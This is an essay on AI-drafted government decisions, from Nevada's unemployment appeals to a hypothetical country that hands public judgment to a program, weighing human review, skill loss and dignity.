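In Nevada, AI is becoming part of the review itself. People denied unemployment benefits there can appeal to a referee, who holds a hearing and writes a ruling. The pandemic left a backlog of more than 40,000 appeals, and in 2024 the state approved a contract with Google for a system that reads the hearing transcript and documents, looks up the law and drafts the ruling. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the referee signs the draft if they agree with it, but if they revise it, the state investigates the discrepancy.

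Accounts differ on how quickly this works. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the department's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, said the software produced a draft in two minutes and a referee could check it in another three to five, instead of spending hours. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the department's own description of the project, reported that turnaround times had fallen by up to 75%. But according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the system was still weeks from launch in March 2026. In tests it had cited the wrong law and missed some of the documents, though the department says it has fixed these faults. By then the department also expected human review to add 10 to 30 minutes. A later opinion piece, The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers,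 faster*, describes the tool as in use.

A referee who sits through the hearing and then spends 30 minutes on a draft is judging the case, but one who spends three minutes on a case with several witnesses is probably giving it nominal review. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that the promised saving "only happens if the review is very cursory". *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021) argues more generally that if there were enough people to review every decision carefully enough to justify it as their own, they could have made the decisions in the first place. That argument is a little too strong, since checking a good draft can take less time than writing one. But the more time a referee saves, the harder it is to believe that she has thought the case through.

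The referee's incentives also favour agreeing with the software's draft. According to the opinion piece, a referee who keeps rejecting drafts becomes the bottleneck in a process designed for speed. The contract's standard is that state workers find the software's decisions correct nine times out of ten. If the software only just meets that standard, a referee who signs everything will get one ruling in ten wrong. Claimants can go to court, but a Nevada court can't substitute its own view of the facts for the referee's. If the referee misses an invented fact in the draft, the claimant may be unable to get it corrected.

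Today's referees know how to write a ruling from scratch, so they have a fair chance of noticing the wrong statute, but their successors may not have that skill. Stanfield said that referees would no longer need to research the law as intensively, and called the system "somewhat of a training tool". It might train new referees well if they use it like the students who got hints, but if they use it like the students who got answers, they may never learn to find a law that the software has overlooked. Unemployment rules take a long time to learn. Staff in California needed at least 17 years to master them, according to an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent.

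Some legal systems forbid this kind of signing. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, points to Tickner v Chapman, an Australian case in which a minister had relied on a summary of people's representations instead of reading them. The judges held that he had to apply his own mind to the representations. American courts focus more on whether there is a satisfactory explanation, which AI can now write. Even in Australia, it is hard to prove afterwards that an official didn't think. Pasquale cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who considered "thoughtfulness audits" and doubted that anyone could easily define rubber-stamping, let alone verify it.

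### Keeping people in practice

Aviation has dealt with a version of this problem for decades, because autopilots do most of the flying. American airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, though they can do these in a simulator. Since 2019, their regular training has also had to include flying by hand in difficult conditions, such as when the airspeed readings are unreliable. These rules apply to every airline and don't depend on passengers requesting a competent pilot.

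Practice may matter even more for judgment than for manual skill. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up well, even if they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without the map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Deciding a benefit claim is much more like these mental tasks than like flying by hand.

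An agency could get the same effect by giving people a random sample of claims to decide without seeing the program's answer. To maintain 38 reviewers with a tenth leaving each year, Southland would need to train about four people a year, which takes 57,000 claims. If the 38 also spent a fifth of their time deciding claims unaided, they would decide another 40,000. Humans would then decide about a tenth of all claims, which would take 18 full-time officials, compared with 190 to decide every claim. The agency would also learn how often its officials disagree with the program about claims that nobody contests.

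The people in the sample would wait longer, and some would get a worse decision if the program is better than the trainees. The agency could compare the two answers before sending out a decision and have a senior official review any disagreements. It could also use old claims. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, simulations and designed exercises can replace routine work, but counting course hours or requiring people to click a button doesn't show that they have learned anything. The European transplant society recommends periodic "AI-off" practice for doctors. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which studies how people build skill with AI, supports testing people without the tool as well, because work done with AI looks equally polished whether or not the person has learned from it.

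Theoretical computer scientists are trying another approach. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee of a leading conference in the field wrote that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but one of them must now explain each paper in a video. This requires something close to judgment, although authors need not have found the proof themselves.

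An agency could borrow the idea by having a referee record a two-minute explanation of why a claim failed, without the draft in front of her. This would make it harder for her to sign a ruling she hadn't read. It would be a weaker test of whether she could have spotted a mistake in the ruling, because people can fluently explain a wrong answer and an AI can write the script.

### When the program is better than the reviewer

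This effort may seem pointless if the program makes better decisions than the people reviewing it. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* argues that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes, a finding that goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

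Decisions are sometimes more accurate when people are involved. Michigan's MiDAS system, which ran from 2013 to 2015, flagged 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent by algorithm alone, and about 85% of those accusations were false. When people worked with the system, about 44% were false. Psyche's article describes the lower rate as far better than the machine's but not much better than a coin flip. However, MiDAS was crude by today's standards, and a government can now buy a much better program.

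Even so, a reviewer can be worse than the program overall and still improve the results of appeals. Suppose Southland's program gets 98% of all claims right and its officials would get 90% right. If officials decided 10,000 random claims, they would make 1,000 mistakes where the program makes 200. But people with good cases are more likely to appeal. If the program was wrong about 2,000 of 10,000 contested refusals, officials who are right 90% of the time would cut the mistakes from 2,000 to 1,000. The benefit would be smaller if officials found contested claims harder than average, as they may. It would disappear if the program improved until a tenth or fewer of contested refusals were wrong.

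At that point, the reply defeats the case for human review as a way to correct individual mistakes. Psyche's article recommends mandatory audits of the whole system instead. But an auditor has to know which decisions were wrong. In medicine, a biopsy or the patient's later health can often show whether a diagnosis was right. There is no such test for whether two people live together as a couple, so an audit of those decisions needs someone who can judge them, or another program that someone has reason to trust. Auditing needs far fewer people than reviewing does, since one competent official could check 2,000 claims in less than half a year.

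The reply also assumes that the country will keep wanting the program to decide. If voters disliked its rules, or the supplier tripled its price, Southland might want officials to decide claims again. Twenty years after automation, it would still have a million claims a year for trainees to practise on, but fewer than two people who could tell them whether their decisions were correct.

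## Whether the loss wrongs anyone or is simply bad

Suppose Southland keeps handing decisions to the program for another forty years, and everything goes well. After housing benefit, it hands over disability claims, planning permission, parole and criminal sentencing, and eventually most of the budget and the drafting of laws. Voters approve each step in an honest referendum. Sixty years after the first step, the state wrongly refuses fewer claims and imprisons fewer innocent people than it used to, and the program's replies to everyone are patient and polite. People run their own lives as they like. They still vote, mostly to confirm the program's proposals, but almost nobody weighs the reasons for a public decision any more.

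If Southland has lost something, it is hard to say who could complain. A burglary is a directed wrong because it wrongs a particular person, who therefore has a complaint. The extinction of a beetle that no one had ever seen might be an impersonal bad, which makes the world worse without wronging or harming any particular person. The end of human judgment in Southland could be a directed wrong, an impersonal bad, or neither.

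In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill imagined a similar case, a despot of superhuman ability and goodwill "managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". Mill separated how well a government manages affairs from how it affects people's character. He thought popular government was better on both counts, most clearly on the second. In Southland the program is better on the first count, so only the effect on character is still in question.

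### Citizens who lose a share in judging

On one view, the handover wrongs the people who live through it because citizens are more than recipients of good decisions. The philosopher Charles Taylor took this view in a 1990 essay, "Irreducibly Social Goods". Rothfork, in *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments*, quotes a passage contrasting people who are merely subject to power with citizens who take part in their own rule. Philip Pettit's work on freedom supports a similar complaint. For Pettit, the slave of a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could.

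In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) applies this idea to an AI that acts in humanity's best interests. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't look after their own interests, and argues that no reward could make up for the loss of autonomy. His main illustration is the "happy slave" of American pro-slavery writing, which he answers with Frederick Douglass's remark that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. But that shows only that the slave owners were wrong about how slaves felt, not that losing autonomy would be bad for someone who really was happy. Southlanders also keep control of their own homes, work and marriages, which people under a full conservatorship may not.

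Each citizen loses fairly little. Southland needed only about 190 officials to judge all its housing claims, so most citizens never judged one, though they might have sat on a jury once or twice. They also lose their standing as people to whom an official has to give reasons. That matters, but it may not matter enough to any one person to give her a right. Joseph Raz's test for collective rights is meant for interests of this sort.

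Consent weakens the complaint further. People who voted for every step can hardly say that the result wrongs them. A woman who voted against every step has a better case, but losing a vote doesn't usually wrong anyone. Her case depends on whether the decisions to delegate can be reversed. In *On Liberty*, Mill denied that a person could sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up for good. The woman has a much stronger complaint if a simple majority can't take decisions back from the program, because each vote has then also limited what she can vote on in future. Otherwise, she is in the same position as anyone else who has lost a referendum.

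She might also want to keep judging with anyone else who is willing. Morauta (2005), in *Rights and Participatory Goods*, argues against an influential view that individuals can't have rights to goods that people can only enjoy by taking part together. Most of the rights he defends are conditional. For example, she might have a right to serve on a jury if enough other people want to serve and a defendant wants a jury. *Cultural Success*, a paper on cultural rights, similarly distinguishes a right to see one's culture succeed from a right to conditions that give it a fair opportunity. If Southland offers every defendant a human jury for sixty years and eventually nobody accepts, she has had her fair opportunity, and her neighbours haven't wronged her by losing interest.

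### People born after the handover

People born later have no vote on how much judgment is delegated to AI before their time. In a 1784 passage reprinted in Macmillan's *Kant Challenges His Society to Embrace Reason*, Immanuel Kant considered whether a church council could bind itself and its people to a fixed doctrine forever. He thought such a contract would be void even if parliaments confirmed it, because one age has no right to stop later ages from correcting its errors.

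A 25-year-old Southlander in the sixtieth year might want to bring back human courts. She would find no judges to teach her and no law school, only an archive of old rulings that she could barely follow. Earlier generations would seem to have wronged her.

Derek Parfit's non-identity problem makes it hard to argue that the loss wrongs future people. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagined a community that chooses a risky energy policy because it will make life slightly better for two centuries. A catastrophe then kills and injures thousands of people. But the policy also affected who was born, because any large policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive, and a child conceived a month later would have been a different child. Parfit observed that when a miners' strike in 1974 made British television close down an hour early, it altered the timing of thousands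 of conceptions. He thought it plausible that after two centuries nobody alive would have existed under the safer policy. If the victims' lives are worth living, the risky policy was not worse for any of them, because without it they would never have lived.

After sixty years this is true of only part of the population. Everyone over sixty was born before the handover began, and some younger people would have been born anyway. But perhaps the 25-year-old's parents met only because her mother moved to another town when the benefits office closed. Then she can't truthfully say that she would have grown up among human judges without the handover, because she would not have been born.

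This removes less of her complaint than it seems to, because the handover was a series of decisions, and she was alive for the last 25 years of it. If the state let its last judges retire when she was twelve, and her school stopped teaching pupils how to argue a case when she was fourteen, those choices affected someone who already existed. Some failures from before her birth count too. Parfit contrasted the risky policy with a lazy technician who doesn't check a tank of nuclear waste. The technician's laziness has no effect on who is born, so it can harm people born long afterwards. An archivist who let the old rulings rot could have harmed her in the same way.

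Parfit also excluded duties that arise from special relations such as promising and political representation. So a parliament might owe something to its future citizens as citizens, whoever they turn out to be.

Parfit himself denied that an act must be worse for somebody to be wrong. He compared two medical programmes that would each mean 1,000 fewer children a year were born with a certain disability. One treats women who are already pregnant, so it helps particular children. In the other, women are asked to wait two months before conceiving, so different children are born. Parfit was inclined to think the programmes equally worthwhile. He suggested that it is bad if the people who live are worse off than those who might have lived. On this view, Southland may have done something bad without wronging the 25-year-old.

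One problem with this idea is that some impersonal theories lead to the "repugnant conclusion", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*. This is the conclusion that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Parfit avoided this by limiting his principle to cases where the same number of people live either way.

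His principle also applies only if the later people are worse off, and in Southland they get better decisions than their grandparents did. Most of them don't miss judging, but that may be because they have adapted preferences, or desires fitted to what they can have. Jon Elster's standard illustration, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), is the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If Southlanders are content only because they have never known anything else, their contentment is weak evidence that they have lost nothing.

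However, their grandparents' pride in jury service may also have been an adaptation to a world where somebody had to serve. Mill thought that the best judges of two pleasures were people who had experienced both. In the thirtieth year, Southland still had many people who had lived under both systems, and a survey of them would have been better evidence than anything it could collect thirty years later.

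Even people who know both may give different answers at different times. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude for signs that users were letting it distort their beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand. But in separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for such distortion. The researchers suggest that short-term ratings may be a poor guide to what people want, or that people may really like to defer. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had written, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

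The strength of later people's complaint depends most on whether they can reverse the delegation. Kant objected to a pact that later generations could not revise. If Southland keeps its archive readable, trains a few hundred judges and lets a majority take decisions back from AI, the 25-year-old inherits a real choice and has much less to complain about.

### A loss without a victim

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) allows for a loss that wrongs nobody. Scanlon held that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Their grounds must concern what happens to individuals, including whether the principle treats them fairly. The value of an ancient tree or the Grand Canyon is not such a ground. So someone who cuts down the tree may wrong nobody, though there can still be a very serious reason not to.

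Languages sometimes disappear in a similar way. On the Isle of Man, parents raised their children in English because it offered better prospects, and the last native speaker of Manx, Ned Maddrell, died in 1974. It would be harsh to say those parents wronged anyone, but many people think something valuable nearly vanished. About 2,000 islanders now know some Manx, partly because researchers recorded the last native speakers.

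In his essay, Taylor tries to explain how a practice can have value beyond the sum of its benefits to individuals. Vuille (2013), in *La notion taylorienne de bien irréductiblement social*, gives the contrasting example of four friends who rent a car for a holiday. The car is good for the group only because it is good for the friends, so its value is not irreducibly social. Taylor accepted that the same is true of dams and national defence, but not of cultures. Nobody could have called a Neolithic farmer in Syria "sophisticated", he wrote, because the farmers' language had no such way of classifying people. Perhaps nobody can be a fair-minded judge, either, in a country where people no longer hear both sides and give reasons. Taylor argued that if such virtues are worth having, the culture that makes them possible is valuable in itself, not as a replaceable tool.

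He also described goods that are good "for us" and not just for me and for you. Hoipkemier (2018) gives ballroom dancing, playing music in a group and friendship as examples. Jury deliberation might be another.

Chandran Kukathas objected that anything valuable must be valuable to someone. Keba (2010), in *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity*, replies that Taylor can agree with this, since his point was that some goods make no sense if one considers each person in isolation. Vuille is more critical of Taylor and finds that neither cultures nor shared goods fit the definition in Taylor's own essay.

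Even if Taylor is right, an irreducibly social good is not the same as an impersonal one. A friendship is good for the friends, so losing it is bad for them. If judging together is like friendship, Southlanders have lost something as a group, and their case is closer to the first answer than to Scanlon's tree.

The idea of an impersonal loss best explains why a loss can still be bad when people consent to it. A homeowner can waive a complaint about her own house, but nobody can waive one on behalf of a tree or a language. The idea also gives Southland a reason to pay for human judges even if hardly anyone wants them. Ferdman (2017), in *Why the intrinsic value of public goods matters*, makes a similar case for the humanities and national parks, and objects to theories that treat people's existing preferences as morally harmless.

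Better outcomes are a much bigger problem for it. If the program is right 98% of the time and officials 90%, as before, officials who decided a tenth of Southland's million claims would make 8,000 more mistakes a year on them than the program would. A family that an official had wrongly refused could ask why it should go without money to keep a practice alive, and the value of the practice would be a weak answer. Adams (2001) discusses Scanlon's claim that what people owe to each other takes priority over all other reasons. Having officials practice on old claims would avoid the family's objection.

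### If people live well

The last possibility is that nothing bad has happened. Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill need not disempower anyone. Sailors with GPS, for example, can manage without navigating by the stars. Sharma and colleagues think a lost skill matters only if people needed it to see the world accurately or to act on their own values. Southlanders might reasonably say they never needed to decide parole cases for either purpose.

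Their feeling that they have lost something may also be a bias in favour of whatever people are used to. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test in 2006 to check for this bias. Anyone who thinks that less of something would be bad should ask whether more of it would be good. If not, they need to explain why the present amount is about right. Before the handover began, hardly anyone in Southland wanted juries of 500 citizens, which ancient Athens often used.

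A decent reply is that human judgment may be valuable in the way a language is. A language with two million speakers isn't twice as valuable as one with a million, but it would be a great pity if no one spoke it. Similarly, a country may need some human judgment but not any particular amount. This would explain why losing nearly all of it is bad even though losing the first half was not, but it gives no support to people who regret every step of the delegation.

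Mill would have doubted that Southlanders live well, because he thought active characters were better for humanity than passive ones. But people who leave sentencing to a program can still be active in other ways. They may build boats, bring up children and settle quarrels at the allotment society, which also requires them to hear both sides. The fourth answer is wrong only if judging public matters adds something to a life that these activities don't. Perhaps it does, since more is at stake when a judgment can send someone to prison, but a contented Southlander could deny this claim about the good life without making any obvious mistake.

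### Judging as a safeguard

Some of the unease about Southland probably comes from a suspicion that things won't stay this good. A perfect guarantee that the program will never get worse, and that nobody will ever seize control of it, would remove any worry about losing human judgment as a protection. Any unease that remained would rest on the claim that judging matters in itself.

Nobody can offer such a guarantee. If there were a 0.5% chance each year that someone captured the program or that it developed a serious hidden fault, the chance of at least one such event in sixty years would be 26%. Without competent reviewers, Southland would be slow to notice and would have nothing to replace the program with.

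This danger gives particular people a complaint, which an impersonal loss would not. A passenger can object to a drunk driver even if they both get home safely. Similarly, a child can object that her parents' generation exposed her to risk, because the adults could consent only for themselves. Sixty apparently good years also offer limited reassurance, because by the end hardly anyone could check that they were good.

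So it is easier to argue for human judgment as a safeguard than as something valuable in itself. The safeguard argument needs no theory of impersonal value, and people who accept the fourth answer can support it. But it would weaken if programs became more trustworthy or if other programs could check them reliably, while any value that judging has in itself would stay the same.

### Rights and duties

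Rights are a good way to deal with directed wrongs. The law could give a child a right to learn how to weigh evidence, or give voters a right to a referendum on taking decisions back from the program. Each right would have a holder who could go to court over it.

Preventing an impersonal bad requires legal duties that don't depend on anyone holding a right. English law already protects historic buildings this way. The owner of a listed building who demolishes it without official permission commits a crime, even if it is her own home and all her neighbours want it gone. In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped work on the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee because it would have wiped out a small fish called the snail darter. The agency building the dam had a duty under the Endangered Species Act, even though the fish had no rights. Legislatures can easily remove such duties, as Congress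 did when it exempted the dam the following year.

They can also be hard to enforce. The Endangered Species Act allows "any person" to sue, but in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) the Supreme Court ruled that conservationists worried about animals abroad could not. Two of them had visited the animals' habitats and hoped to return, but they had no definite plans, so the court found that they had not shown an injury of their own. A Southlander who sued over the decline of human judgment could easily lose for the same reason. A public inspector with a statutory power to act would not need to show a personal injury.

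## Whether dignity is the right name for the loss

Southland's parliament would need a reason to protect human judgment before it could appoint an inspector to do so. Human dignity is an obvious candidate, since it already appears in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and in many constitutions. But people use "dignity" to mean at least three things: the status of each person, the standing of an office such as a judge's, and the worth of humankind as a whole.

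### Treating a person as a thing

Dignity, in its most familiar sense, is a status that forbids others to treat someone as a mere object. Philosophers usually trace this idea to Kant. It explains what can be wrong with a single automated decision. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) points out that a fully automated process usually takes in no further information about the person and may judge her by statistics about groups. The housing applicant whose one-off payment the program counted as regular income could fairly complain of such treatment. According to *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022), respect for her dignity would require "respectful deliberation" about her own circumstances, though not a favourable result.

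People often appeal to dignity to end an argument. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) calls dignity a "debate stopper", because it rules out any justification that treats a person as a mere means. An agency that humiliates claimants, for example, can't defend itself by showing how much money this saves.

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) defines "dignity loss" as a perceived loss of value, or disrespect shown to an individual or group. After sixty years of delegation, nobody in Southland has such a complaint, because the program considers everyone's circumstances and answers politely. An inspector who used that definition might find no cases there.

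Perhaps only a human can respect a person, so that even a courteous program treats people as objects. On that view, every automated decision violates someone's dignity, so the agency's first automated refusal was already an ordinary wrong, and Southland is no longer a case in which each step was acceptable. The view also doesn't help defend the right to human review, which Adam-Prassl thinks has failed to protect dignity even in individual cases.

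### The dignity of an office

For most of its history, "dignity" meant rank. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, the word was not an established term for the equal worth of all people until about 1830 to 1850. The French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 used it for the privileges of public office. Waldron (2009) observes that a king, a bishop and a professor each had a different dignity. This older sense partly survives in courtrooms, where people stand for a judge they have never met.

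Judging can lose this kind of dignity without anyone treating a claimant badly. A referee who signs a draft ruling after three minutes keeps the title but does much less of the work that earned it respect. This idea of dignity fits cumulative delegation better than Kant's does, because it concerns a practice rather than the treatment of a particular claimant. However, an office can have traditions and standing without being worth keeping. France had public executioners for centuries, often from the same few families, and few people think the country lost something valuable when it abolished the death penalty in 1981 and no longer had an executioner.

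Waldron suggests in *Law, Dignity and Self-Control* that human dignity gives every person a high legal, political and social status that once belonged to a few. For example, British peers accused of serious crimes once had the privilege of being tried by other peers. The House of Lords held the last such trial in 1935, when it acquitted Lord de Clifford of manslaughter after a car crash. If everyone is now a kind of peer, perhaps everyone's rank includes judging fellow citizens and being judged by them. Southland would then have lowered the rank of its whole population, even though people there are still one another's equals.

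This is an ingenious way to identify who loses, but it doesn't show that they lose much. Parliament abolished the peers' privilege in 1948, and few peers today are likely to feel worse off without it.

### The dignity of humankind

Kateb's *Human Dignity* (2011) distinguishes the equal status of individuals from the "stature" of the human species. He treats both as existential ideas, concerned with recognising what people are, and leaves the aim of reducing suffering to morality. So the species might lose stature even if every human life improved. Others, including Stern and Gaylin, accept that each human has dignity but deny that the species does. It is easy to shift from one idea to the other. The title of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), refers to humanity, while its subtitle refers to safeguarding "the human person".

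Kateb bases human stature on language and the free creativity it makes possible. It isn't obvious that Southland has lost any of this. Its program is a human invention, and people don't usually think less of humanity for building telescopes that show more than the eye can see.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gives a more useful argument in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), a book about genetic engineering. Parents have always shaped their children through upbringing, but a grown daughter can look back on hers critically and decide what to keep, which she can't do with a genome her parents designed. She would remain dependent on a decision she can never revise, and Habermas thinks this would damage the equality between designers and the people they design.

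Human dignity in his strict sense exists only between persons who can make claims on one another. An embryo can't yet do that, so he doesn't base the case for restraint on its rights. But he thinks that something may be "not for us to dispose over" even if it doesn't have the absolute protection of a person.

His reason comes from what he calls an ethics of the species, in which equal rights depend on how people understand themselves as human beings. In the bioethicist Mary Varney Rorty's summary, people have to see themselves as authors of their own lives, see others as persons of equal birth who are authors of theirs, and want to live morally together. A technology that eroded these beliefs could damage the basis of everyone's rights even if it violated no individual's rights.

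Habermas also describes a series of steps that resembles cumulative delegation. A country first allows genetic screening for a few severe diseases, and later allows doctors to alter genes to prevent such diseases. Given the first step, the second is "not only non-objectionable but consistent". But the line between preventing disease and improving people is blurred, so it becomes hard to stop at prevention.

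This argument could apply to judgment. People who expect reasons from one another, and answer for their own, see themselves as responsible for their common affairs. Southlanders would be governed well, but if they had never judged a public question, or seen anyone else do so, they might come to think of government as outside their control, like the weather.

The analogy is weakest on irreversibility, the strongest part of Habermas's original case. A genome can't be undone, whereas Southland may be able to take decisions back from the program, and in the meantime its people still direct their own private lives. The change in self-understanding is also only a prediction. Habermas doubted that he had succeeded even halfway, and claimed to offer grounds for caution, not a conclusive moral argument. *Ruptured formalism* finds a sudden shift in his position. He had wanted philosophers to abstain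 from judging how people should live, but he makes an exception when the self-understanding of the whole species is at stake.

Habermas would probably not have called Southland's loss a violation of human dignity either. He warned that the term would lose its critical force if stretched too far, because nobody may weigh rights against other things as they weigh goods. If Southland's officials make thousands more mistakes than the program, the country has to weigh the value of their judgment against those mistakes.

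### Humanity in the law

Some legal texts protect humankind as such. UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) describes the genome as, "in a symbolic sense", the heritage of humanity, and directs states not to permit practices contrary to human dignity, such as reproductive cloning. UNESCO's member states adopted it unanimously, as a moral commitment rather than a treaty. The ban is hard to justify as a protection for the clone, who would never exist if everyone obeyed it, but a duty owed to humanity avoids that problem.

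France went further and made reproductive cloning and eugenics crimes against the human species. In a chapter of *Human rights and human dignity* (van Beers, Corrias and Werner, 2014), the lawyer Florence Bellivier distinguishes these from crimes against humanity, which concern people as cultural and historical beings. The French Civil Code also requires people to treat human remains with "respect, dignity and decency". When a private exhibition displayed preserved corpses in 2009, two human rights groups sued, and France's highest civil court approved a ban because the display was commercial. Exhibitors have a duty here even though a corpse can't claim or waive a right.

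These rules concern bodies and genes, and none mentions judgment. But they show that lawmakers can cite dignity as the reason for a duty that has no right-holder, and Southland's inspector would need a law of that kind.

### When dignity overrides someone's wishes

If dignity belongs to no individual, nobody can waive it, even for herself. In the early 1990s, Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, worked in discotheques where customers threw him short distances onto an air bed. He wore protective gear and wanted the job. Two mayors banned the events. Lower courts sided with him, but in 1995 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, upheld the bans, reasoning that respect for human dignity is part of public order. Wackenheim replied that there was no work for dwarves in France and that dignity consisted in having a job.

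He lost again before the UN Human Rights Committee, which found in *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002) that the ban did not discriminate against him. France had argued that it would be shocking to abandon a basic principle for one man's material interests, to the detriment of the community he belonged to.

A Southlander could find herself in a similar position. Suppose she faces trial for a burglary she didn't commit, and the program convicts fewer innocent people than human judges do. She asks to be tried by the program. If the state sends her before a human judge for the sake of humankind, it raises her risk of prison to keep a practice going. She could fairly object that the state is using her as a means, which dignity in Kant's sense forbids.

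It is also unclear who could release Southland from a duty to humankind. Its voters are only a small part of humanity, and they can't speak for people who aren't born yet. If no vote could ever lift the duty, the people whose judgment dignity was supposed to protect would be unable to decide a large question.

### Five other names

Experts on AI risk tend to use words other than "dignity". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, has a category called "loss of human agency and autonomy", which includes people delegating key decisions to AI. The category covers both a person's control over her own life, which Southlanders have kept, and a people's control over its public affairs.

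A good name for the loss should make clear why there is one even though decisions have improved, and who loses. It should still apply even though people consented, and it should suggest a remedy. It should not imply that ordinary delegation to officials and experts is wrong, since every large society needs it. Sienicki and Sienicki, for example, don't count delegation alone as a permanent loss of agency.

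*Collective self-government* is the most political of the alternatives. Engin and colleagues argue that authorisation is a relationship between humans, so a chain of authority that ends in an algorithm doesn't lead back to anyone. They don't think it is enough that humans wrote the algorithm's rules, because rules written in advance are inadequate for the most important public decisions. This explains how a country can lose something even if its decisions are excellent. But Southlanders governed themselves when they voted for every step, so the complaint is strong only if their votes have become a formality or they can't reverse what they voted for.

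In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that the slave of a kindly master still lacks freedom from domination. Interference that a person controls, however, is not domination. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit imagines someone who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard, to be returned only at 24 hours' notice. The friend does not dominate him by refusing him a drink tonight. By the same reasoning, the program does not dominate Southlanders who can take decisions back from it, however rarely they do so.

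Domination also requires a dominator. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) considers a self-driving car that won't exceed a certain speed. The car makes its user slow down without commanding her to, and the paper finds it unclear whether the people who set the limit coerce her. In Southland, the dominator would be any supplier or minister who could change the program unchecked. Without such a person, little is wrong under Pettit's theory, even though almost nobody exercises judgment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a 2024 paper by Bales that separates domination from "disenfranchisement", in which AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. Disenfranchisement describes Southland better than domination does.

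*Human capabilities*, as Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum use the term, are the things people are really able to do and be. Someone who is fasting has the capability to eat, unlike someone who is starving. Similarly, adults who can judge public questions but choose not to have not lost a capability, but their grandchildren have if they never learned how. Bhorat argues in *The Right To Be Free From Automation* that automating moral and political decisions leaves people with less capacity for them. The capability view identifies well who loses, and children can't have consented to the loss. It also allows a good deal of deference, which Sharma and colleagues don't regard as a problem in itself. But on this view, nothing would be lost if schools taught everyone to judge and most people then chose not to.

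*Shared understanding* is the public's ability to follow and check the reasons for decisions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) warns that a decision by an advanced AI with a known objective can look more legitimate than an official's subjective judgment, especially where nobody can verify it. But few people understand how a central bank sets interest rates, so requiring shared understanding risks condemning ordinary expertise. A program that produced clear explanations of its decisions might even spread understanding. As Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note, AI advice can bring expertise to people who couldn't otherwise get or afford it, so the effect of delegation depends on what people had before.

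On the *stewardship* view, judging is an inheritance that each generation holds for the next. Kateb uses the word for humanity's care of nature, but it suits languages and crafts too. A trustee can't give away property just because she has no use for it, so one generation's consent to delegation doesn't settle the matter. The remedy is to keep enough people in practice to pass the skill on. Delegation to officials and experts is harmless on this view because they carry on the practice.

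| Name for the loss | Explains it when outcomes improve? | Who loses | Survives consent? | Remedy | Spares ordinary delegation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity of each person | No, if everyone gets respect | The person treated as an object | Disputed | A more respectful decision | Yes |
| Dignity of an office | Yes | Office-holders, or everyone who shares the rank | Not if voters abolish the office | Officials who really judge | Yes |
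| Dignity of humankind | Yes | Humankind | Yes, but nobody can waive it | Unclear, perhaps a ban | Yes |
| Collective self-government | Yes | Citizens together | Only if votes are empty or irreversible | Real power to take decisions back | Yes, if officials answer to citizens |
| Freedom from domination | Only if someone has unchecked power | Each citizen | Yes, if people can't withdraw it | Public control over the program | Yes, with the same control |
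| Human capabilities | Yes, if people can no longer judge | Each person, above all children | Yes, for children | Education and real opportunities | Yes |
| Shared understanding | Not if the program explains itself well | The public | Partly | Explanations people can check | Doubtful |
| Stewardship | Yes | Later generations, or nobody in particular | Yes | Keeping the practice alive | Yes |

Stewardship does best on these tests. Self-government and domination are more urgent, however, if Southlanders can no longer reverse their decisions.

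### A reason for a duty

Stewardship also doesn't explain which inherited practices are worth preserving. Medieval Europeans inherited trial by ordeal, and their descendants were right to abandon it. Dignity may explain why judging, unlike trial by ordeal, is worth preserving.

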